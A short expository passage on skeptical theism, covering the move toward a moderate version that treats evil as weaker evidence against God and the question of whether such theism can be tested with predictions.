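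Benton, Hawthorne and Isaacs think skeptical theists should claim instead that our ignorance makes evil a smaller problem than people often suppose. Climenhaga suggests something similar, and Wykstra has moved in this direction himself. In 1984 he wrote that suffering was not even weak evidence against theism, but he later called that claim "reckless".

This more modest view also gives skeptical theists a better answer to the charge that they have made theism untestable. Rowe suggested that, on their view, no amount of suffering could count against God. Perrine replies that moderate skeptical theists expect to see some of God's reasons, so a world where every evil seemed pointless would be evidence against theism. If he is right, theism differs from the excuses in parapsychology that fit any result.

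But the test is very easy to pass, since the pain that makes us pull a hand out of a fire already has an obvious purpose. To make the test harder, a skeptical theist would have to say roughly how often we should expect to see God's reasons, and for what kinds of suffering. Perrine and Wykstra hope that theists will develop more specific versions of theism that predict facts about good and evil nobody has yet investigated. Skeptical theism may make suffering weaker evidence against God, but until theists develop those versions, it gives them few new predictions to test.
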